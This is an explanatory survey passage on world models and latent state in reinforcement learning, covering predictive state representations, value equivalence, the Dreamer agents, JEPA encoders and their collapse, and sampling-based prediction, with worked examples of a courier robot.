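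Such weights always exist, because each test has a fixed probability of success from each hidden state. "Wait, push, and it opens" succeeds with probability 0.81 if the door starts unlocked and 0.18 if it starts locked. The two basic tests have the pairs (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 1), and any other pair is a weighted sum of these. In general, with n hidden states, each test has a list of n probabilities, and at most n such lists can be independent. Littman and colleagues use this to prove that a linear PSR, which computes every prediction as a weighted sum, never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states. No test has to be longer than n steps.

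In the door example, the PSR is no smaller than the belief, because both have two numbers that add up to 1. The PSR is attractive because the robot can check each prediction by pushing the door, whereas it never observes the lock. Littman and colleagues hoped this would make PSRs easier to learn than hidden states, but they left the demonstration to later work.

A PSR can be much smaller if its calculations don't have to be weighted sums. In an example from the same paper, a system drifts at random along a row of five hidden states, and a "reset" action sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes a 1 only if it resets the system when the system is already at that end. After a reset, the probability that the next reset gives a 1 starts at 1 and falls as the system drifts, to 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375 and so on towards 0.2. Two consecutive numbers from this sequence identify the agent's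 place in it, so two tests are enough, while a linear PSR needs five. A fixed window of recent history would not be enough, because the last reset may lie outside it.

A summary that predicts observations may not be enough for choosing actions. Suppose the courier reads "urgent" on a label and then loads the parcel face down. If no later observation depends on the label, a summary can drop this fact and still predict every future picture, but the reward for a quick delivery depends on it. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) states the general proposition that a summary can be sufficient for prediction without being sufficient for control. This is consistent with the ordering of the four standards, because Ni and colleagues require an observation-predictive summary to predict the reward as well.

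### When the summary is only nearly sufficient

Subramanian and colleagues define an "information state" as a summary that predicts the reward and its own next value. One of their examples is a machine that wears out while an agent decides when to stop and inspect it. The agent can keep track of just the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then, rather than a belief over all possible conditions. It can do this without knowing how quickly the machine wears out, which it would need to know to update a belief with a Bayes filter.

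A learned summary will rarely meet the conditions exactly. An approximate information state therefore allows two errors:

- the predicted reward differs from the true expected reward by at most ε
- the predicted distribution over the next summary differs from the true one by at most δ

There are several ways to measure the second error. A simple one is to add up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. If the agent then acts as well as possible according to its approximate model, the value it loses compared with the best policy is at most

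2ε/(1 − γ) + γδ · span(r)/(1 − γ)²

where span(r) is the gap between the largest and smallest rewards.

The two terms come from adding up the errors over time. A reward error of ε can recur at every step, and the discounted errors then sum to ε/(1 − γ). An error in predicting the next summary can make the agent expect a much better or worse future than it will get. This error can also recur at every step, so the second term is divided by (1 − γ)². The total doubles because the agent can both underrate the best policy and overrate its own.

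In one example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The model gives two possible next summaries probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, but the true probabilities are 0.81 and 0.19, so δ = 0.02. The bound is then 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0, and the largest possible value is 10. The 1.8 comes from the error in predicting the next summary. With γ = 0.99 and the same errors, the bound is 200, but no policy can earn more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

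The guarantee is also hard to use because ε and δ must cover the worst error over every history and action. A low average error in training does not establish them, since the agent might be badly wrong in a rare situation that its own plan leads it into. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on training running summaries with reinforcement learning, instead bounds the expected loss over the histories that the agent's behaviour produces. Its measure is how much information the history adds to the summary about the quantity that determines the reward. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) tightens an earlier version of the worst-case bound.

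Designers still use the two original conditions as a guide. *AURA* (2026), for example, applies both to a robot policy's compressed memory.

### Predicting yourself is too easy

The self-predictive standard needs its reward condition because a summary can be perfectly predictable from the previous one while carrying no information about the history. For example, if the encoder turns every history into the number 7, the next summary is always 7. Ni and colleagues point out that self-prediction must therefore be combined with some other requirement.

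They also prove that correct values can take the place of reward prediction. If the agent knows what an action is worth and can predict the next summary, it can work out the immediate reward by subtraction:

r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)]

If an action is worth 10, the next summary is worth 10 on average and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the action's immediate reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. So, in principle, an agent that learns values can learn a self-predictive state with only one extra training task, predicting its next summary.

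Ni and colleagues used this result to compare three of the standards with the same learning algorithm. Their agents learned values alone, values plus the next summary, or values plus the next observation. In one set of tests, the agents controlled simulated robot bodies, and each observation included between 16 and 256 irrelevant random numbers. As this count grew, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted their own summaries. This fits the theory, because only the observation predictors had to model the noise.

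The value-only agents did not need to model the noise either, yet they did worse than the agents that predicted observations. In 20 small grid worlds where the agent had a partial view and received a reward only on finishing the task, agents that predicted observations did best on average, those that predicted their own summaries came second, and value-only agents came last. A value-only agent must learn from rewards alone what to remember, and rewards are rare in these worlds, while every step provides an observation to predict. The minimum a summary must contain is therefore a poor guide to what an agent should learn to predict. None of these experiments used camera images, where irrelevant detail is a much larger problem.

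### Value equivalence

The transition model can leave things out too. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a simplified model is as good as the true one for planning. Let v be a function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of its value. For a policy π, a model produces an updated estimate:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

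Here the policy supplies the action a, and the model supplies the reward and the next state s′. Many planning methods repeat this calculation. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. A model can predict the wrong next state and still be value equivalent to the environment, as long as every function in the set assigns the same number to the wrong state as to the right one.

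The choice of policies and functions determines how much freedom the model has. With 10 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 360 free numbers. If it must give the right results for every action and for five independent functions, at most 200 remain free. With ten independent functions, only the true transition model qualifies. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies or functions can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it, and that only a perfect model is left when all policies and all functions are included.

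For a narrow task, the freedom is valuable because a small model can't represent everything. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained in the usual way, by maximising the probability of the observed transitions. They restricted the capacity of both and used each to plan in simple environments, including a set of four connected rooms and a pole balanced on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally produced better policies, especially when capacity was lowest. The usual training objective doesn't take into account which errors affect the plan. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) similarly criticises classical model learning because it can devote effort to irrelevant aspects of the environment. Grimm and colleagues also suggest that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model.

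### The courier and the blue room

Suppose the courier's model keeps the robot's position and the locks but drops wall colour. There are ten rooms, and only room 7 is blue. The model always predicts correctly which room the robot will enter, but it gives every room a one-in-ten chance of being blue.

For a delivery to room 7, let the value function v be 10 in that room and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, entering room 7 is worth 9 and entering any other room is worth 0 under both the true model and the simplified one. The two models agree for every other delivery too, because no delivery's value function depends on colour.

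Now somebody tells the robot to go to the blue room, so v is 10 wherever the walls are blue. Under the true model, entering room 7 is still worth 9 and entering any other room is worth 0. Under the simplified model, entering any of the ten rooms is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, so the robot can only guess. Nobody could have predicted this failure from the robot's long record of successful deliveries.

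Grimm and colleagues' theory shows which new goals a model can handle without further training. A model that gives the right results for some functions also gives the right results for any weighted sum of them. But a weighted sum of functions that ignore colour also ignores colour, so practising deliveries, however much, does not prepare the model for a goal that involves the blue room.

The failure is less severe if the robot's memory lacks colour but its camera still supplies it. The robot can then search for the blue room, planning its way around the locked doors, and will visit 5.5 rooms on average before it succeeds. If the encoder itself discards colour, the robot cannot tell when it is in the blue room. A person could fix either problem by telling the robot that the blue room is room 7, which turns the request into an ordinary delivery.

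### Economy and new goals

Kim's paper, a conceptual review with no experiments of its own, places learned models on a spectrum from those trained to reconstruct every pixel, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent, to those further along, like MuZero, that keep only what affects values. Kim argues that a latent state is better when it keeps the information its task requires and drops information that interferes, not simply when it keeps more.

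This is good advice when the job is known in advance. Remembering the television picture would use up the courier's capacity without helping any delivery. But Kim also acknowledges that states built around values are specific to a reward and may lack the information needed for a different task. An exact belief, where it is small enough to compute, is enough for any reward that depends on the hidden state, provided the model is correct.

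An agent that takes instructions from people cannot know all its tasks in advance. Each new kind of request adds functions its model must handle, and Grimm and colleagues' result implies that with enough of these functions, only the true model could handle them all. This link between the range of an agent's tasks and what it must represent is also central to the proofs about whether capable agents must have world models.

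In practice, requests don't cover every possible function. People making requests of a courier mention rooms, colours, objects and colleagues, but hardly ever a particular pattern of dust on the floor. Kim suggests that an agent planning from language should keep the distinctions that language can refer to, such as objects, their relations and their positions. By that test, the courier should have kept wall colour even though no delivery depended on it, but could have dropped the exact brightness of each pixel.

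An agent can also keep a compact state for everyday decisions and store old observations separately. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) notes that the full history always qualifies as a state for making decisions, so a complete archive loses nothing. A courier with such an archive could search its old pictures for blue walls when the request arrives. But long memories take a lot of resources, and Kim warns that retrieval can return outdated information. For example, somebody may have repainted room 7 since the courier photographed it.

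## Learning a latent model from experience

An agent that starts without a transition model or an observation model can learn substitutes for both from recordings of what it observed and did. The best-known design is the recurrent state-space model. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as part of PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated robots from camera images. The next three agents in that line, all called Dreamer, also used it.

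### One step of the model

The latent state has two parts. The first is a memory mₜ (the papers write hₜ), which the network computes without any randomness. The second is a random part zₜ, which the network draws from a probability distribution. Each step goes as follows:

1. Update the memory from the previous latent state and action: mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. Before the new observation, output a distribution over the random part, called the prior: p(zₜ | mₜ).
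3. After the observation, output a corrected distribution, called the posterior, and draw zₜ from it: q(zₜ | mₜ, oₜ).
4. From mₜ and zₜ, decode a reconstruction of the observation and a prediction of the reward.

Suppose the courier robot turns towards a door that has been out of view. The model updates its memory with the turn, and the prior covers what the camera might now show. When the picture arrives, an encoder network combines it with the memory to produce the posterior. The decoders then estimate the picture and the reward from the latent state alone.

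The prior and posterior correspond to the prediction and correction steps of a Bayes filter. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, compare the pair to a Kalman filter without the linearity assumption. To forecast, the model samples zₜ from the prior instead of the posterior. It can simulate thousands of futures quickly because it neither needs new images nor has to generate any.

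A model with only the random part has trouble remembering, because every fact has to be passed through a new random draw at each step. If the model has only the memory, it can produce just one future for a given sequence of actions, even when the door could turn out to be open or shut. Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet with each part removed and found that both mattered on all six of their control tasks, and that the agent did not learn at all without the random part.

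PlaNet collected its own training data, starting with five episodes of random actions. It trained a model on these episodes, used the model to plan its actions in new ones, and added those to the data. After 1,000 episodes, its scores on four of the six tasks were within 15% of those of D4PG, a strong model-free agent that had used 100,000 episodes. On the other two, PlaNet did better at making a simulated cheetah run (662 to 524) and much worse at spinning an object with a finger (700 to 985).

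### The training loss

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third Dreamer agent, DreamerV3. Its world model learns by minimising a loss with three terms, added up over each step of a recorded sequence:

L = Σₜ (L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep)

- L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | mₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | mₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | mₜ, zₜ)
- L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])
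- L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

Here q is the posterior, p inside the KL terms is the prior, and cₜ records whether the episode continues. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(z) ln(q(z)/p(z)), which measures how much the observation changed the prediction. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that the training procedure treats the bracketed expression as fixed.

The prediction loss, L_pred, is low when the decoders give high probability to the actual picture, reward and continuation. Minimizing it makes the latent state carry information about all three.

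The dynamics loss, L_dyn, holds the posterior fixed and moves the prior towards it, so the model learns to predict what it will encode next. The representation loss, L_rep, holds the prior fixed and moves the posterior towards it, so the encoder learns states that are easier to predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn because, if it dominated, the encoder could make its states perfectly predictable by discarding all information about its input, like the encoder that turned every history into the number 7.

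The floor of 1 gives further protection because neither of these two terms affects training when the divergence at a step is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

PlaNet's loss, which has a single divergence term, is an upper bound on the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded pictures, so reducing it favours models that make the recordings likely. DreamerV3's loss is no longer exactly this bound because it adds a floor and separate weights, but these changes let Hafner and colleagues use the same settings for simple games and complicated 3D scenes.

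### Surprise that training cannot remove

Suppose the door is open half the time and nothing in the robot's history indicates which. The best prior then gives "open" and "shut" 0.5 each. The door comes into view and is open, so the posterior gives "open" a probability of 1. The divergence is

1 × ln(1/0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

This is exactly one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Training can't remove this surprise. If the prior gave "open" a probability of 0.9, the divergence would be 0.11 when the door was open and 2.30 when it was shut, for an average of 1.20. Any prior other than 0.5 has an average above 0.69. Only more information, such as from a microphone that picks up the door closing, could reduce the average further. So when the divergence stops falling, a developer can't tell from that alone whether the model is poor or the environment is unpredictable.

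The encoder could avoid the surprise by leaving the door out of zₜ, but the decoder would then draw the wrong door half the time. If the door is the only surprise at that step, the floor also keeps the representation loss from pushing the encoder to drop it, because 0.69 is below 1.

### How a latent state differs from a belief

The recurrent state-space model samples one zₜ and passes only that sample to the next memory update, whereas a belief state carries every possibility forward. If the sample represents the door as open, the rest of that simulated future follows from an open door, much as in a particle filter with one particle. The model can represent both an open and a closed door by simulating many futures, but PlaNet simulated only one per candidate plan so that it could compare more plans. A plan whose outcome depended on the door could therefore score well by luck.

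The posterior also only approximates the one Bayes' rule would give, because a network computes it in one pass and its form is restricted. PlaNet's zₜ consists of 30 numbers, each with its own normal distribution, while DreamerV3's consists of separate variables that each take one of a fixed set of values. In both models, these parts are independent of one another once the memory is fixed.

Suppose two fire doors always open and shut together, but the encoder stores them in separate variables. If the prior gives each door a 0.5 chance of being open, it also gives a 0.5 chance to one being open and the other shut, which never happens. The surprise when both doors come into view is then 1.39 nats, twice what it should be. The encoder can fix this by storing both doors in one variable, and training favors this because it lowers the representation loss.

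The probabilities need not be calibrated either. With DreamerV3's floor, if the door is the only surprise at a step, the dynamics loss doesn't correct the prior for "open" as long as it is between about 0.37 and 0.63. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the prior and posterior, so neither assigns any outcome a probability of 0 or 1. This keeps the divergence finite when something happens that would otherwise have had zero probability, but it makes small probabilities less accurate.

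Islam and Huber describe another way the prior can fail. In many standard tasks, a single picture reveals almost the whole state, so the encoder can rely on the picture and the prior gets little useful training. To counter this, they hide random blocks of each training picture, vary the hidden share from step to step, and train the decoder only on the visible pixels. When they planned with the learned models, results improved on three of four control tasks and stayed about the same on the fourth, in which a pole already swings out of the camera's view.

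### DreamerV3 and the first diamonds

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The hardest was finding a diamond in the building game Minecraft. The player has to obtain 12 kinds of item, starting with a log and ending with the diamond. Each episode takes place in a new random world and lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. The agent received a small picture, its inventory and its health, and it earned a reward of 1 for each new kind of item.

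DreamerV3 learned a world model from its own play in Minecraft, without human examples, while a separate network learned to choose actions in futures simulated by the model. The agent found at least one diamond in each of ten training runs of 100 million steps, while none of the model-free agents in the comparison found any. Each run took about nine days on one graphics processor.

An earlier version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the trained agents still obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The researchers had also made the game easier by letting blocks break within a few steps. In the normal game, a player may have to hold a button for 400 steps to break a block, and an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would do that with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

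DreamerV3 learns its latent state by reconstructing observations and by predicting rewards and values. Researchers blocked each of these learning signals in turn on 14 tasks and found that DreamerV3 depended mainly on reconstruction. This fits Ni and colleagues' finding that agents struggle to learn what to remember when rare rewards are their only feedback. Some later models do without reconstruction, but they need another source of frequent feedback.

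### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of video of people playing, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. Learning from recordings matters most for robots, because a half-trained robot can do damage.

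Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent state-space model with two transformers, networks that look up relevant information among earlier inputs instead of compressing it all into one memory. The first has 400 million parameters and compresses each video frame, which it learns to do by reconstructing frames with random patches missing. The second has 1.6 billion parameters and predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions, starting from random noise and refining it in four passes. The compressed real frame takes the place of the posterior, and the generated one takes the place of the prior.

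The researchers then trained a policy inside the frozen model and tested it in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. The policy made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes after being trained to imitate the same recordings.

Dreamer 4's 0.7% isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%. Dreamer 4 had twice as much time per episode, but it had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard, including for crafting, and could not practise in the game.

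The researchers also had a person play inside the model. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. The earlier model tended to add large structures that the player had not built.

Dreamer 4 seems to have needed action labels for little of what it learned. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video had action labels, it got 85% of the benefit of full labels on one measure of picture accuracy and all of it on another. It also responded fairly well to actions in two regions of the game for which it had video but no action labels. This is promising for robotics because the internet has far more video than recordings of motor commands.

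Dreamer 4 is larger than its predecessors and slower to sample from, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview since updated to cover it. Several 2026 designs instead start from the smaller DreamerV3. *Dreamer-CDP* removes image reconstruction, and *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* makes the world model hierarchical. *Embodied Graph* uses a relational model. Its prediction error, unlike DreamerV3's, stayed almost level in simulated futures of up to 500 steps.

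An agent built on the language model GPT-6 Astra has got further in Minecraft than these Dreamer results. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), it got past diamond equipment in a run of 36,000 steps and reached 16 of the 24 milestones toward killing the game's final dragon. The agent stores pictures in files and looks them up later.

### How much the memory holds

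Dreamer 4's transformer has a context of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. If a player turns away from a house for ten seconds, the frames showing the house are no longer in the context, and the model must generate the house without them when the player turns back. Hafner and colleagues cite this short memory as one of the main reasons the model is far from a full copy of the game.

DreamerV3 has no such cut-off, but its training has a similar effect. It trains on sequences of 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds of Minecraft. The memory can contain older information, because each sequence starts from a stored latent state. But training can't directly teach the network to keep a fact that becomes useful only after the sequence has ended. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that DreamerV3 may find diamonds so rarely because its long-term memory is weak.

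*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) compares three kinds of memory in mazes. The agent sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it and has to keep returning to coloured targets, so it does better if it remembers where they are. DreamerV3 has a fixed-size recurrent memory, which it rewrites at each step. TWISTER uses a transformer. R2I uses a state-space network, which also has a fixed-size memory but updates it by a simpler rule that makes it easier to train on long sequences. The table gives average scores by maze size.

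| | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always taking the shortest path | 137 | 215 | 277 | 311 |
| Human player | 126 | 172 | 195 | 201 |
| DreamerV3 (recurrent) | 121 | 186 | 108 | 46 |
| TWISTER (transformer) | 85 | 100 | 95 | 72 |
| R2I (state-space) | 123 | 200 | 223 | 172 |

The recurrent agent does well in the two smaller mazes, but its performance drops sharply in the larger ones. The state-space agent is the best of the three agents at every size and beats the human player at the two middle sizes. Burchi and colleagues suspect that the transformer does poorly in small mazes because it has to pick out the right memory at every step, with no built-in preference for recent ones. The three agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory type. The human scores come from only ten episodes.

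A longer context window helps a transformer only if the model can find the right item in the window. Tirmazi (2026), in *Context Compaction for World Models*, trained small models to predict the rooms of a randomly generated game world as an observer wandered through it. To check that a model was retrieving a room rather than guessing from recent ones, Tirmazi kept the last five steps and replaced everything earlier with history from another world.

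A standard transformer with a window of 128 steps could not reproduce a room last visited 262 steps earlier. Tirmazi then added an outside program that stored the whole history and chose which parts to put in the window. This let the models retrieve rooms from up to four times beyond the window without retraining.

Another design fitted 1,020 steps into the same amount of computer memory by restricting its lower layers to the most recent steps. The model could retrieve rooms when given true frames, but lost most of this ability when given its own predictions. When an agent plans or practises inside a model, the model runs on its own predictions, so a memory test on real recordings can overstate how well it will remember.

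### New state or new weights

After training, an agent can take in new information by updating its latent state, which is quick and happens at every step. It can also train further on new recordings, which changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network computes.

If somebody shuts a door in the courier's building, the robot only has to update its latent state, because its weights already cover doors that open and shut. But if workers refit the door to open with a pull, and every door in the training data opened with a push, the robot's transition model is wrong. Its weights then have to change, because recording the door's position more accurately won't correct the model.

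If the training data had included both kinds of door, one failed push might have been enough for the latent state to record which kind this was. An agent with more varied training can handle more changes without retraining.

Burchi and colleagues use weight changes for a different purpose, to remember the layout of a single maze. At the start of each test episode, the agent copies its trained networks. It then trains the copy at every step, with half the data from the current episode and half from earlier training. The image encoder and decoder stay fixed because the mazes have different layouts but their walls look the same.

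In the largest maze, this raised DreamerV3's score from 46 to 185, TWISTER's from 72 to 240 and R2I's from 172 to 244. TWISTER's and R2I's new scores are above the human score of 201. The method made almost no difference where an agent was already close to the best possible score. It also needs time to work and a lot of extra computation. In the largest maze of a 3D version, R2I earned 53.7% more reward per step after 4,000 steps.

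Mixing in old data prevents the networks from fitting a few recent observations too closely. This is safe in the mazes, where the old data still describes movement correctly, but the old data about the refitted door is wrong. If half the recorded pushes come from before the refit and nothing in the latent state distinguishes the two periods, the model will learn that a push works half the time. The agent would need to discard the old recordings of that door, or mark them as out of date, while keeping the rest.

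An agent may still act poorly after its world model has been updated correctly. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) trained DreamerV3 on a series of small grid-world tasks and kept all the old recordings. The world model retained the earlier tasks, but the network that chooses actions did not. An agent of this kind may also have to retrain its policy whenever its model changes.

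## Predicting images or predicting representations

DreamerV3 learned what information to keep in its latent state mainly by reconstructing camera images. Researchers disagree about whether a model of a physical scene should predict images. Some build models that generate future video frames, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and Genie 4. Others, most prominently LeCun, build models that predict an abstract encoding of the next observation without generating the image itself.

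According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, LeCun objects to predicting frames because reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant details of light and texture. A robot crossing a street doesn't need to know where each leaf on a tree will be in a second, but a frame predictor still has to predict a position for every leaf.

### Worlds made of frames

Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that a user can move around in. It generates 24 frames a second, each based on the description, the earlier frames and the user's navigation commands (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). The user can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather or a new character.

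The team tried Genie 3 with SIMA, an agent for 3D virtual worlds. SIMA received a goal and sent navigation commands, and Genie 3, which had no access to the goal, generated what happened next. Parker-Holder and Fruchter give no success rate for SIMA and do not describe Genie 3's training data.

Genie 4 came out on 27 October 2026 (Science and Technology Daily, *世界模型*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the model adds sound and lets the user direct events, characters and the camera in plain language while the scene runs. In a robotics experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. The release page gives no training data or test scores.

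Typed events and captions are a weak substitute for an agent's own actions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that the agent doesn't necessarily perform the events itself, and that it can directly perform only a limited range of actions. A caption such as "the arm picks up the pipette" also describes an outcome. A robot needs to know whether a particular motor command would produce that outcome, and a generated arm picking up the pipette doesn't show this.

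### Predicting the encoding

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the version that agents use, an encoder E turns each observation into a vector, zₜ = E(oₜ). A predictor F takes this vector and the action, and tries to match the encoding of the next observation:

L = ‖F(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

When the courier robot turns towards a door, the predictor has to predict the encoding of the next picture accurately, but no part of the system has to reproduce the picture itself. If the encoder leaves out the grain of the wood, the predictor never has to forecast it. To plan, the robot can encode a picture of its goal and search for actions that it predicts will lead to a similar encoding.

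V-JEPA 2 (2025) first learned from web video. Its developers then trained V-JEPA 2-AC, a version that takes actions as input, on 62 hours of robot recordings from the DROID dataset. *World Models and Planning*, a wiki page on JEPA research, reports results on robot arms in two laboratories, without further training there. The robots picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts in both laboratories. They did the same with a box in 80% of attempts in one laboratory and 50% in the other.

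Predicting encodings also takes little compute, which helps a planner that has to compare many futures. Genie 3 runs in real time, which is fast enough for one player. But a model that takes a second to generate a second of video would need five minutes to simulate 300 one-second plans one after another.

### Collapse

A frame predictor's target is fixed because it comes from the camera. A JEPA's encoder produces both the input and the target, so training can reduce the loss by making the target easier to predict. The loss can even reach zero through what researchers call collapse, where the encoder gives every picture the same vector, like the encoder that turned every history into the number 7.

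One way to keep the encoder from producing the same output for every input is to take an encoder that already works and freeze it, so that training can't change the target. Another is to produce the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and stop the loss from adjusting that copy directly. The second method often works, but it depends on well-chosen settings, and a constant output would still have a loss of zero.

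A newer method, SIGReg, penalises collapse directly. It pushes the encodings in a batch towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. It projects the encodings onto many random directions and tests whether the projected numbers in each direction follow a standard bell curve. If all the encodings are the same, the projected numbers in each direction are identical, and the penalty is large. LeWorldModel, a 2026 JEPA with 15 million parameters, uses SIGReg to train its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels.

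SIGReg doesn't prevent every kind of collapse. Suppose the courier's training recordings come from a thousand buildings, and the encoder gives each building its own vector, which stays the same throughout a recording. The next encoding is then perfectly predictable, and the thousand vectors can form a bell-shaped cloud, which satisfies SIGReg. But the encoding doesn't contain the robot's position or anything else its actions could change.

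*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure on DROID, where the room, lighting and objects change between recordings. Differences between recordings accounted for 75% of the variation in the encodings, compared with 28% in a simulated task with a nearly constant background. Plans made with the collapsed model scored zero.

To fix this, they trained an extra network to infer the action from two consecutive encodings. If the encodings are identical, the network can't tell a left turn from a right turn, so the encoder has to include whatever the robot's movements change. This helps preserve information about the robot's body and the things it pushes, but doesn't directly preserve information about things that move by themselves, such as a person walking towards the door.

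### Planning with several encodings

H-JEPA, from a team that includes LeCun and other researchers at AMI Labs, stacks several JEPAs. Each level has its own encoding and predicts in time steps twice as long as those of the level below. The levels learn from recorded observations and actions, without rewards. The top level makes a coarse plan to reach the goal, and the first predicted state in that plan becomes the target for the level below. The bottom level outputs motor commands.

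The main test used a four-legged robot in a simulated maze. A single-level JEPA reached the goal in 18% of attempts, while a three-level JEPA reached it in 73% and used less computation for planning. Both models predict encodings, so the result supports using several levels but doesn't show that predicting encodings works better than predicting frames.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of longer time steps from the effect of different encodings. When all three levels shared one encoding, the success rate was a little over half what it was with different encodings. When they planned with the bottom level alone but measured the distance to the goal in the top level's encoding, the success rate was 22%. Most of the improvement therefore required both longer time steps and different encodings.

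The higher levels kept information about the robot's position in the maze but lost information about its legs, which swing back and forth quickly. This fits LeCun's argument that a model should drop details it can't predict. But this separation appeared only in environments where some features changed much faster than others. In the two simulated manipulation tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and picking up a cube, the higher levels dropped little information. On DROID, two levels produced arm movements closer to a human operator's than one level did, though the researchers have not yet run these plans on a physical robot.

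### The ball behind the screen

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the left or the right with equal chance, and nothing in the history indicates which. Call the left exit −1 and the right exit +1. If a model predicts position y and its loss is the squared error, its average loss is

½(y + 1)² + ½(y − 1)² = y² + 1

The average loss is lowest at y = 0, so the model learns to predict that the ball will be in the middle, where it never appears. Predicting one side would double the average loss, from 1 to 2. A robot that puts a catcher at the predicted position will catch nothing, though it would catch half the balls by picking a side at random.

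A model trained to predict frames with a squared error gives each pixel its average value over the two outcomes, so the predicted frame wrongly shows a half-bright ball at each exit. This is one reason early video predictors produced blurry pictures.

A JEPA's prediction depends on how its encoder represents the ball. If one number in the encoding follows the ball's position, the model predicts the middle again. If the encoding has one number for "ball on the left" and another for "ball on the right", the model predicts the average of the two outcomes, (0.5, 0.5), which happens to be a correct belief state. The training loss does not favour this second encoding.

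The loss is lower in a third case, where the encoder leaves out which side the ball is on. The two outcomes then have the same encoding, and the error disappears. This is a weakness in the argument for dropping unpredictable detail, because unpredictable detail can still be relevant. In one of Zhang and colleagues' environments, a distractor moves smoothly and occasionally jumps to a random place. The higher levels lose its position, which is harmless because the agent doesn't need it. If the task were to catch the distractor, the same training would remove the information the agent needed most.

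### Drawing samples instead of averages

A model can avoid predicting the average of the possible frames by sampling one of them. Modern video generators usually start from random noise and refine it into a frame, so one sample can show a sharp ball on the left and another a sharp ball on the right. As with the random part of PlaNet's latent state, an agent needs several samples to find out that the ball could come out on either side.

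*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) adds sampling to JEPAs. Its predictor starts from a random point and moves it towards a possible encoding of the future. Training uses flow matching, in which the network receives a point partway along a straight line from random noise to the real future encoding and learns which way to move it and how fast.

Flow matching also minimises a squared error, but its finished samples don't end up in the middle. In the ball example, a point at the start of its path carries no information about its destination, so the average movement from there leads to the middle. Halfway through, however, a point at 0.5 is about seven times as likely to be on its way to the right exit as to the left, so the average movement from there is to the right. Points that started to the right of centre finish at +1 and the others at −1. A single large step from the start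 would land every point in the middle, so the model either takes several small steps or uses a network trained to predict the average velocity over the whole path.

The spread of the samples also shows the agent where it lacks information. Feng and colleagues score a plan by how far its sampled futures are from the goal, then give it a bonus for the spread. The bonus favours plans that take the agent to places it can't predict, such as the far side of a cupboard.

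They tested this in simulated kitchens, where a robot had to find its way to a fridge that was sometimes out of view. The table lists successes by how much of the fridge was visible at the start. The single-prediction model is LeWorldModel, and all the models used the same frozen image encoder.

| Share visible | Single prediction | Sampled predictions | Sampled, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
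| 0.5 to 0.8 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
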